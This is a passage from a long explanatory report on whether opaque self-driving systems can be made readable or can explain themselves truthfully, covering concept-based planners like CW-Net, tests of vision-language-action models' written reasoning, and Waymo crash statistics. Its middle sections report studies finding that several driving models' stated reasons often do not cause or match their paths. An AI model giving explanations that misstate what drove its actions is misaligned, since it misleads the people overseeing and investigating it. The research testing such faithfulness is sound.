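The size of a decision tree depends heavily on which quantities it can use. If the right rule for a turn is to go when the oncoming car is more than six seconds away, a tree that can use the arrival time needs only one question. If it can use only distance and speed, one at a time, it has to approximate the rule in steps. A tree that groups all speeds from 10 to 15 metres a second together must require a distance of 90 metres to be safe at 15. It will then wait for a car 89 metres away doing 10 metres a second, although that car won't arrive for nearly nine seconds. To avoid such mistakes, the tree needs many more questions, or an engineer has to think of dividing distance by speed.

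Rudin and colleagues, who otherwise deny that readability reduces accuracy, accept that making a model extremely small nearly always does. Readable systems in published work have handled correspondingly narrow tasks. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues trained decision trees to copy neural networks and proved that some of the trees behaved correctly, but the tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and playing simplified versions of Pong. In 2020 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues trained a network to keep a car in its lane using only 19 neurons to decide the steering. A larger, less readable network processed the camera images first, and the car didn't have to handle junctions or give way to anyone.

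The Intelligent Driver Model is a very small controller with a handful of constants, and its 77 points on nuPlan show how much a system can achieve by staying in lane and avoiding the car in front. It can't decide to go round a delivery van, because its formula covers only acceleration. In *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, Bellone, Sell and Soe think that decision trees and simple rules may struggle with busy traffic but suit shuttles and delivery vehicles in restricted areas. For ordinary roads, they recommend combining opaque perception with readable decisions. Their position paper includes no tests, but Look's results give some support to this combination.

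### Where opacity buys something

With perfect object data, using a readable planner has lowered the score by about one or two points out of 100 on nuPlan's ordinary scenarios and about three to five on the hard ones. Good and mediocre readable planners differ by more than that. It is hard to say what these gaps would mean on a road because the scores combine safety with comfort and progress, so a two-point lead could come from smoother braking or from fewer crashes.

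How much readable perception would worsen driving is unknown, because none of these tests included a readable perception system. The planners received their objects either from the simulator or from a network. The near-absence of competing readable systems suggests that the loss would be large, and the bird and flower classifiers don't yet change that.

The comparison is least settled for forecasting other people's movements. PDM-Closed scored 92 with a very crude forecast and 86 with none, so on ordinary roads a readable forecast seems to be enough. Such a crude forecast would be useless against a driver who suddenly swerves, but UniAD's learned forecasts failed there too. In the hardest group of HUGSIM scenarios, where most of the inserted cars steer at the test car, the best textbook planner scores 13.0 and the learned model WA-JEPA scores 13.6. Four other new learned models score between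 21.6 and 28.7 in the corresponding group on other versions of the simulator. Those figures aren't directly comparable, since UniAD's overall score varies by several points between versions. Still, they suggest that learned systems may be starting to do better where a driver has to respond to what somebody else is about to do.

None of these benchmarks includes the strongest commercial systems. The software in Waymo's and Tesla's cars was built with far more data and engineering than UniAD or WA-JEPA, and it might beat every planner in the tables. The companies may also have better rule-based planners than any that academics have published. Gao and colleagues assert that today's driverless fleets run on rule-based planners, but they cite no source, and the claim doesn't match Waymo's own description of its system.

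## Can an opaque driving system explain itself truthfully?

A company that prefers an opaque planner may still want it to explain its decisions. The explanation is useful only if it is faithful, which researchers can test by changing the stated cause. If a car supposedly stopped because of a traffic cone, it should drive on once someone removes the cone. If its path supposedly depends on a sentence it generated, editing that sentence should change the path.

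Developers mainly use four kinds of explanation.

| Method | What a person sees | Does the decision depend on it? | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence map | The parts of the image that affected the output most | It depends on the pixels, not on the map | What the network made of those pixels |
| Cost map | How undesirable each place on the road is | Yes, if the planner takes the cheapest path | Why a place is expensive |
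| Named concepts | Scores for phrases such as "close to cyclist" | Yes, if the planner has nothing else to go on | Why a concept scored high |
| Written reasoning | A few sentences about the scene and the decision | Sometimes, and often only slightly | What else affected the path |

### Which pixels mattered

An influence map highlights the parts of a camera image that contributed most to an output such as braking. One way to make it is to cover a small patch of the image, run the network again, record how much the braking changes, and repeat this for every patch. Other methods use the strength of the network's internal responses at each position.

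A saliency map, which brightens the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, can expose a shortcut. If a network brakes because a dashboard light is on, the light will be bright on the map and the pedestrian in front of the car will be dark. But the map doesn't show which feature of a bright area influenced the network. A bright patch over a pedestrian could mean that the network responded to her posture, her distance or the stripes of the crosswalk behind her.

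A map of the image also can't show the influence of anything outside the image. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which planners' paths hardly changed when researchers badly corrupted the images, but changed a lot when they altered the car's reported speed. If engineers scale each map so that its strongest point is bright, every map will have a bright point, even when the image made almost no difference to the path.

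Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to make the network itself easier to map. A driving network contains many *feature maps*, grids of numbers that record how strongly it responds at each position in the image. Several of them may respond to the same object. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn therefore added a term to the loss function:

diversity loss = −(sum, over all positions, of the strongest response in any feature map).

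The method first scales each map so that its responses add up to at most 1. If two full-strength maps both concentrate on the traffic light, the sum is about 1. If one concentrates on the light and the other on the car ahead, the sum is about 2 and the loss is lower, so training spreads the maps over different objects. In the CARLA driving simulator, the single-camera network completed more of its routes than the leading systems it was compared with, and reportedly committed fewer infractions.

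Mirzaie and Rosenhahn scored the maps partly by measuring how well the highlighted areas overlapped with reference regions of the image. A high overlap shows that the network responds where a person would expect it to, which makes the map plausible but not necessarily faithful. They also measured how closely the responses correlated with the car's controls. This is more relevant to faithfulness, but a red light and a queue of stopped cars tend to appear together, and a correlation can't show which made the car brake. Erasing the light from the image and rerunning the network would give better evidence.

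### What each place on the road costs

Some planners use a network to score how bad it would be for the car to be in each place at each of several future moments. The planner samples possible paths, adds up the scores along each one and ranks the paths by total score.

Suppose a straight path crosses three places with penalties of 1, 9 and 1, and a path round an obstacle crosses places with penalties of 2, 3 and 2. The totals are 11 and 7, so the car goes round. An engineer can see that the car went round because of the 9, and can check by lowering it to 4. The straight path then totals 6, so the car takes it.

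The last step of the decision is therefore readable, and its explanation is faithful as long as the planner takes the lowest-cost path. Tesla's extra outputs, described earlier, don't offer this assurance, because the network can steer without using them. But the earlier step, in which the network assigns the costs, remains opaque. A cost map would show the penalty the network had given Elluswamy's puddle, but not whether it was for the water, a suspected pothole or a shadow.

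### Choosing a path through named concepts

Another design attaches names to the numbers that determine the car's path. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional introduced this design, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), and tested it on a real car. They described it in the 2024 preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

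They began with an opaque planner that receives a list of objects from separate perception software. It works in four steps:

1. A network proposes several possible paths.
2. Other networks turn the scene and each path into a string of numbers, *z*.
3. A final layer, the *reward layer*, calculates from *z* how closely each path resembles human driving.
4. The car takes the path with the highest reward.

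Motional's engineers had trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving, using inverse reinforcement learning.

To build CW-Net, Kenny and colleagues removed the reward layer and put two new layers in its place. The first is a concept classifier, which turns *z* into scores for named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second is a new reward layer, which receives only those scores. In symbols, the original calculation was

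reward = *R*(*z*),

and the new one is

reward = *R*′(*C*(*z*)),

where *C* is the classifier and *R*′ the new reward layer. They trained the two together, the classifier to match labels for types of scene and the reward layer to choose the paths that the original planner would have chosen. They froze the rest of the network, so its weights did not change.

For example, the new reward layer might multiply the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" by 2 and subtract the score for "close to another vehicle".

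| Possible path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Carry on | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The car stops. The first concept contributes 0.8 of the 1.1 difference between the two rewards, and the second contributes 0.3. The test car's dashboard showed the chosen path's scores as percentages, so here the driver would see 80% and 30%.

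On nuPlan, the new version's results were within 1 percent of the original planner's on every measure. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) gives the same figure for the published version. Making this one stage of an opaque planner more readable therefore barely affected driving performance. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan contest, though rather weak at setting off from a stop. Because the new reward layer copies the original planner's choices, it also has that planner's faults, several of which appeared on the road.

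### Three wrong guesses about why the car stopped

According to the preprint, Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on a closed course or private lot with an experienced safety driver behind the wheel. Tomov, a member of the team, says they also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. The team describes three situations in which the driver misunderstood what the car was doing.

In the first case, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and vehicles were parked nearby. When the driver manually drove the car further from them and switched self-driving back on, the score fell and the car set off.

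This is a reasonable but imperfect test, because moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone. The researchers also used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts apparently ran alongside the planner and didn't control the path. If so, the display gave evidence about what caused the car's behaviour but didn't contribute to that behaviour.

In the second situation, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although there was no vehicle in front. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, with almost the same pattern of speeds and scores, so the cone evidently wasn't the cause. The display's explanation was wrong about the road, but it correctly identified the concept that made the planner stop.

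In the third situation, which involved a cyclist, the car stopped safely every time. The score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent, although anyone watching would have concluded that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

A later analysis justified that caution. It showed that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the input features needed to account for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have ended in a collision, and the car's built-in rule-based safety systems overrode it. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the emergency braking came on when the car got too close.

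The low score was a useful warning, but it didn't identify the fault. The planner could have been missing the cyclist, or the classifier could have been mislabelling something the planner did use, and the researchers needed the later analysis to tell which. The display also couldn't name the actual cause of the braking, because CW-Net explains what the planner chose, and the car can instead act on a backup system outside CW-Net. No concept triggered the braking in this case, although Tomov writes that one does whenever the car brakes.

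### What the concept names leave out

Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that people can see how CW-Net gets from concepts to an action, but not how it gets from a scene to those concepts. CW-Net can show that the car is stopping because the scene resembles training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but it can't show why the network found them similar. In the case of the cone, an engineer would still have to discover what about that spot resembled a stopped vehicle. The networks that propose possible paths are equally opaque, so the concepts can't explain why a better path was not proposed.

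The names may also describe the scores poorly. In the preprint, the classifier had an average recall of 77 percent and an average precision of 23 percent. It found about three-quarters of the scenes that had a given label, but when it reported a concept, it was wrong more than three times out of four. MIT News reports that the published version learned its concepts from 130 million labelled examples and credits this with making them accurate, but gives no comparable precision figure.

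CW-Net drove almost exactly as well as the original despite so many false alarms. A planner that depended on what these labels mean should have driven worse, which suggests that the scores carry information their names don't describe.

The design makes this quite likely. The reward layer can rank one path above another only if their concept scores differ. But "close to cyclist" mainly describes the scene, which is much the same whichever path the car considers. Information about which path is smoother or safer may therefore have to reach the reward layer as small differences between scores. An engineer who read those scores would know which numbers decided the path, but might be misled about what they stood for. The image classifiers mentioned earlier had the same weakness, since they stayed accurate when their "named features" were random words.

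Engineers could check whether a concept's name matches its effect by changing its score. If they raised "close to cyclist" from 1 percent to 90 percent in a scene with a cyclist, the planner should choose a path that gives the cyclist more room. If the path changed in some unrelated way, the name would be misleading. The three road tests changed the car's surroundings. They are good evidence about those stops, but they don't show whether each concept generally has the effect its name implies.

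### What people learned from the display

For the preprint, Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study in which 120 people followed reconstructions of the three situations. One group received CW-Net's explanation, and the other received a generic one so that both had a similar amount to read. Both groups then rated how far they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken first impression. The average rating was much lower with CW-Net's explanation (3.37) than with the generic one (5.46).

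An explanation that contradicts a belief will usually weaken it, whether or not the explanation is faithful. If the display had given the sun's glare as the reason, people might also have stopped blaming the cone. The study would have tested faithfulness better if a third group had received a plausible but wrong explanation. It shows that people can understand and use the concepts, but the case that the explanations are faithful rests on CW-Net's design and the road tests.

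MIT News reports that in online studies for the published version, the explanations helped non-experts better predict what the car would do. The studies used driving recorded in Las Vegas. Predicting the car's behaviour is more useful than rejecting a wrong explanation, because someone who can predict a mistake has a chance of preventing it. But neither version measured whether the explanations prevented crashes. The closest evidence is the safety driver's decision to approach the cyclist more slowly.

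According to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026), researchers still have to show that CW-Net reveals flawed reasoning early enough for people to intervene reliably. Its display may be more useful to engineers reviewing a test than to drivers, who can't watch the road while reading percentages on a dashboard.

### Editing the written reasons

*Vision-language-action models*, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, generate a written reason before they generate the car's path. The reason isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, so it can mention a dog pulling on its lead or a driver waving someone across. Developers usually train and test these models by comparing the text with a reference text and the path with the one a human driver took. A model can do well on both comparisons without using the written reason to produce the path.

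Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, tested this by training several versions of the same model, each with different information removed. They used about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each scene after receiving the exact positions of nearby objects and the path the human driver went on to take. The table gives the scores for three-second plans.

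| What the model had | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, written reasoning, and text giving its speed, past movement and route | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| The same, without the reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| The same, without the reasoning or the images | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| Images and reasoning, without the text about speed, movement and route | 79.2 | 54.6 |

In another test, Song and colleagues kept the full model but replaced the decision in its written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The closed-loop score was 92.2, almost unchanged.

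On these figures, the reasoning contributed nothing to the driving. But removing the images made no difference either, which suggests that the test was too easy. The model seems to have used the same shortcut as the image-free network described earlier, and reasoning about what is on the road is of little use to a model that can score 92 without images. The results don't show that written reasoning would be useless in a test where the shortcut failed.

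In a further, more telling experiment, the researchers reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and left the images unchanged. The planned path changed direction, but the written reasoning, which depended more on the images, still supported the original manoeuvre. An engineer who trusted the text would have predicted the wrong direction. The researchers found this contradiction in every sample they inspected.

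Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models that other teams had already trained and released. They took the reasoning that a model had generated, edited it, put it back and let the model produce a path. Since even a harmless change of wording can shift the path a little, they also tried a paraphrase and subtracted its effect:

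effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase.

If rewriting "nudge left" as "nudge right" moves the path by 0.9 metres on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the change of meaning accounts for 0.6 metres. The table gives each effect as a percentage of how far the path moved when the cameras were blanked. The last column shows how often the unedited path ended on the side stated in the model's reasoning.

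| Model and data | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM scenes | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV scenes | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM scenes | 7% | None | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV scenes | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV scenes | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

The driving model AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its stated direction, but changing the stated decision had little effect on the path. Replacing the reasoning with a string of meaningless dots had a larger effect. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may produce both the reasoning and the path. A stated reason that matches an action is therefore only weak evidence that the reason caused the action.

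Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Alpamayo-R1 further trained with reinforcement learning, shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning changed the path no more than a paraphrase did, but rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and by 2.1 metres at its end. The written decision therefore does affect this model's driving. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak because this effect is only a fifth of that of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and 2 metres is more than half the width of a lane. The figure doesn't separate sideways movement from changes in speed, but either could matter in traffic.

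The poor match between Alpamayo's stated and actual directions may be partly due to the measure of actual direction, which was the side on which the path ended. Alpamayo's reasoning often describes a small movement within the lane, such as a nudge to the right to clear a barricade. On a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that follows the road for 50 metres ends up about 2.5 metres to the left of where it was pointing at the start. If it also nudges half a metre to the right, it still ends up about 2 metres to the left, and the comparison counts a true statement as false. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended a median of 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions, where this problem hardly arises.

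Manalu and colleagues also reran three of the models after erasing objects from the camera images, along with their shadows and reflections. Each erased object, such as a stopped truck, was one that the model's reasoning had listed as relevant to its decision. The new reasoning consistently left out the missing object, so the text did depend on the images. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of this mismatch but do not report how often it happened.

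*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between a model's written reasoning and its driving. Its researchers gave two driving models different reasons for the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. Each model produced nearly the same path whichever reason it was given, as long as it also had the images or the car's recent movement. They conclude that the reasoning is ornamental, but that is too strong a claim to make about every model, given the 2-metre shift in Alpamayo-1.5. Still, none of these studies found a model whose written reasoning fully explained its driving.

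### Taking reasons from a planner that has them

One possible cause of the problem is that the reference texts are themselves explanations written after the fact. When GPT-4.1 justifies a path it has been given, its justification may be unrelated to the human driver's reasons for taking that path. Gao and colleagues try to avoid this with Neuro-Symbolic Drive, the system described earlier that learns from rule-based planners. A rule-based planner produces a path by carrying out a series of steps, so a record of those steps faithfully explains the path.

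Gao and colleagues leave out loop counters and other details in the raw record that would not help the network. A record might become "following the route, slower car ahead, two faster options rejected as unsafe, keep the gap". For each type of scene, they use the most reliable of their three planners. The training data come from 520 nuPlan scenarios.

They compared short accounts, which state what the planner decided at each step, with longer ones that also explain why it rejected other options.

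| Training target, with three cameras | Average path error over three seconds | Paths beyond the error limit |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.47 m | 8.3% |
| Short account and path | 0.28 m | 6.9% |
| Detailed account and path | 0.26 m | 6.4% |

Most of the gain came from the short account, whereas in Song's result training with written reasoning made no difference. This may mean that reasons taken from the planner's own steps are more useful to a network than reasons composed afterwards. However, the two teams used different models and tests, and path error here means distance from the rule-based planner's path.

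Gao and colleagues describe the reasoning as tied to the action "by construction". That is true of the rule-based planner, but the network that learns from it could learn to produce the right account and the right path separately, as other models seem to do. The network produced better paths after training with accounts, which shows that the accounts helped it learn, but not that it uses the account it generates when it drives. An obvious test would be to change "keep the gap" to "overtake" in the account and see whether the path changes, but they report no such test. They also caution that the network inherits the planners' blind spots, and that they have tested it only in simulation, without letting it control the car.

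Even if the network passed such a test, its explanation would cover only part of the decision. People could read the reason "slower car ahead", but how the network recognised the car would remain opaque, as it is in CW-Net.

### Asking a driver instead

People's explanations of their own driving can also be wrong. For example, drivers asked to demonstrate a lane change leave out half of the steering. It would be unfair to reject a car's explanation for failing a standard that no driver has to meet. But software can meet a higher standard, because engineers can replay the same second of traffic with a truck removed or the car's explanation changed, which they can't do with a human driver.

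In each of the safety driver's mistakes in the CW-Net tests, the driver picked the most noticeable thing near the car that would normally make a vehicle stop (the passenger zone, the cone and the cyclist). People may explain their own braking in the same way. These explanations would usually be right, since a cyclist in front of the car usually is the reason for braking. They would be least reliable when the cause was unusual, which is when an investigator is most likely to ask for one.

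## Can a good safety record stand in for an explanation?

If a driving system's explanation of its behaviour may be wrong, a regulator could ignore it and count crashes instead. A few years ago, driverless cars had not travelled far enough for crash counts to be informative, but Waymo's now have.

### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

The most independent crash count comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The researchers have submitted the study to a journal. IIHS paid for it, but the mileage data comes from Waymo, and the crash descriptions come from the companies' own reports to NHTSA.

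Until 2025, NHTSA made companies report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers don't report roughly half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. Of the 736 crashes across all companies, 159 met this standard, counting doubtful cases, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with nobody driving.

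The data on human drivers came from police records and official mileage for the same urban areas, and excluded motorways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's rate ÷ people's rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Someone injured | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
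| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hitting the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The widely reported figure of 68 percent fewer crashes comes from the first row. In the last two rows, the interval includes 1, so the data don't rule out that Waymo's cars did no better than people, or worse.

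The mix of cities hardly distorted the total, even though Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, where people have more reported crashes per mile than in San Francisco. At each city's human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 192 crashes. They had 64, which is 67 percent fewer. The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, a figure based on two crashes.

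Thirty-one of the 64 cars were also empty, which makes the injury figure look better than the driving alone would justify. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the size of this effect using reports from several companies. In its comparison, somebody was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless cars' crashes and 66 percent of the human drivers'. Counting only driverless cars with people in them raises the first figure to 44 percent, which closes about two-fifths of the gap.

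The human drivers in these comparisons include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues accept that this fairly represents how people drive, but say that doing better than these drivers doesn't make a car "safe". The UN rules set a harder standard, that of a competent and careful driver.

### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo publishes a running comparison that covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, in five urban areas and again excluding motorways. The counts below are calculated from its rounded percentages and differences. The intervals are approximate and allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count.

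| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

The airbag figure matters because empty cars can't explain most of the difference. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

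These percentages depend heavily on the choice of human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh's study uses 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people don't report, which raises the rate by nearly half. It also gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh's San Francisco figure also covers Oakland and other places across the bay. Both choices are defensible, and Waymo's cars crash less than humans in either comparison, but "90 percent fewer than humans" means little unless readers know which drivers the cars were compared with.

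Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) announced two further studies, which the company carried out itself and the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted after peer review. One compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places at the same times of day, over 127 million miles. People crash two to six times as often per mile between midnight and 4 a.m. as they do on average, and the share of driving done overnight is about four times as large for Waymo as for people. According to *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), the company's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have had in the same places at the same times, including 189 fewer between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

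About half of the benefit came at night, when more drivers are tired or drunk. An automated car doesn't get tired or drunk, so it can avoid the crashes this causes without any special skill in reading traffic. The study still found significantly fewer injury crashes in every period, including the middle of the day.

Insurance claims give a better idea of who was to blame, because a claim against Waymo depends on liability. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. In that study, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent car models.

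All this evidence comes from one company, Waymo, and covers its whole operation, including its maps, its choice of streets and the remote staff who help cars in unclear situations. It compares that operation with human drivers, not a readable planner with an opaque one. The safety record could be due to Waymo's learned parts, or to written checks that caught those parts' mistakes.

### The crashes that remain

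Jang compared the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data and so can include companies that don't publish it. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waymo's cars also had fewer injury collisions with other vehicles at junctions than expected, 15 against 404. Driverless cars now seem comparatively good at the left turns that once seemed to need a human driver, though neither comparison accounts for cars choosing routes with fewer such turns.

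Rear-end collisions have fallen least. Waymo's cars were in 88 that caused an injury, compared with 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of its injury crashes. The driverless car is usually the one in front. In Jang's data on the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

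People may run into driverless cars because the cars brake when a human wouldn't. Jang looked for signs of this by checking how often driverless cars were already stationary when another car hit them, and found that this was no more common than for human drivers. This suggests that driverless cars aren't being hit because they stop for no reason, but it is weaker evidence about whether they brake sharply while moving.

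Counting crashes doesn't entirely avoid the problem of explanations, because companies write the crash descriptions and somebody has to interpret them. Jang used a language model to read the descriptions and told it to judge from the points of contact alone which vehicle had hit the other. Separate records of where the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The model's answer matched those records in only seven of the 26, apparently because of how the descriptions were worded. Jang relied on the contact records instead.

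### How far is far enough?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to learn anything about them. Suppose that deaths happen independently and at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of none in *n* miles is

e^(−*rn*).

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record this long would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives

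*r* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without a death.

Waymo's 271 million miles look close to that, but the record includes a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues found none up to the end of 2024. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. A fair comparison has to count this crash, even though nobody would blame the Waymo, because the human figures include drivers who were hit while standing still. With one death the upper bound becomes about 4.7/*n*, and the distance needed rises to about 470 million miles.

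The human rate also depends on where and how it is measured. On ordinary streets in the four cities that Teoh studied, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, which is the right way to compare it with one company's cars. Using it would reduce the 300 million miles to about 136 million. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths in its cities.

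Showing that a self-driving car is somewhat safer than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it isn't worse. If a company's cars really caused 20 percent fewer deaths, the company would need more than 5 billion miles of driving to have an even chance of proving any improvement at this level of confidence.

Serious injuries are common enough to support a firmer conclusion, and we can reasonably expect a car with very few of them to kill few people too. That inference could be wrong if the car had a rare fault that was usually fatal. A fault that appeared once in a billion miles and killed five people would probably not show up in the present record.

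### What happens after an update

The calculation assumes a constant rate, but companies often change their software. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because, it reasonably argues, splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. It adds that most of the miles are recent because its fleet has grown quickly.

Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it drove about 100 million in the next six months, or nearly 4 million a week. Suppose a software version stays in use for six weeks and covers 23 million miles. It would have about 16 injury crashes at Waymo's present rate and about 88 at the human rate. That difference is large enough to reveal a version as bad as a human driver well within six weeks. But 23 million miles without a death gives an upper bound of 13 deaths per 100 million miles. This is 13 times the human rate, which is far too high to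 show that the version causes no more deaths than human drivers do.

How much of a safety record still applies after a software change depends on what the engineers changed. If they change a written rule, as Uber did when it removed its braking delay, they can identify the situations it affects and still rely on the record for the rest. If they retrain a network, they can't be sure how much of the record applies without new tests. More of a safety record therefore stays valid after a change when the software is readable, even if it drives no better.

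Before approving a new version, Waymo tests it and prepares a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It doesn't rely on its crash record for this approval. It says it uses the crash figures afterwards to check the process, not to establish what is safe enough.

### Tesla's missing denominator

Nobody can do the same calculation for most other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not how far they drive, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

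Tesla publishes figures for the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars. By Tesla's own count, cars using the system go much further between collisions than the average American driver. But the customer has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. Suppose the software would crash every 50,000 miles on its own, and the driver prevents 99 of every 100 crashes. Together they would crash once every 5 million miles. Excellent software with an inattentive driver could produce the same result, and we couldn't tell the two cases apart from the collision figures. The comparison with the average driver is also uneven, because Tesla's cars are newer than average and its customers choose where to use the system.

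Tesla's robotaxi service is a closer match for Waymo's, but when it opened in Austin in June 2025, each car carried an employee who could intervene. Tesla also had the descriptions of its early robotaxi crashes withheld from the public as confidential business information. Without those descriptions, researchers can't separate serious crashes from trivial ones the way Teoh and colleagues did, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether Tesla's cars are dangerous.

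### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. The rule is one of the clearest on the road, and most people can see why it exists.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo drove round a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district then reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. One car did so just after a child had crossed in front of it. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars in December. The district recorded more violations after the update. It had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo had refused. The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026.

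One case from that month shows how hard it can be to assign fault. According to the NTSB's early account, the car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. The assistant made the immediate mistake, but the system's design may also be at fault, because the car needed help with flashing red lights and one person's answer was enough for it to proceed.

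For most of the other violations, the public accounts describe what the cars did but don't establish whether a learned part or a written rule was responsible. The repair depends on which it was, since a network that missed the lights would need training on more pictures of school buses, while a rule that let the car go too soon would need rewriting. Violations continued after the November update, so the first repair was incomplete, but an outsider can't tell whether Waymo had misdiagnosed the fault or had found only one of several.

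These violations barely affect Waymo's safety statistics, because a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone hasn't crashed. The cars could be very safe on average over 271 million miles and still have a persistent weakness around school buses.

An officer with the Austin school district's police told reporters that 98 percent of drivers who receive one ticket for passing a school bus never receive another, and contrasted them with Waymo. The comparison is a little unfair because it treats a whole fleet as a single driver, and Waymo's cars in Austin meet far more school buses than any one person does. But the cars all run the same software and share its weaknesses, and a company that can correct every car at once ought to do better than a ticketed driver.

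### Getting in the way of an ambulance

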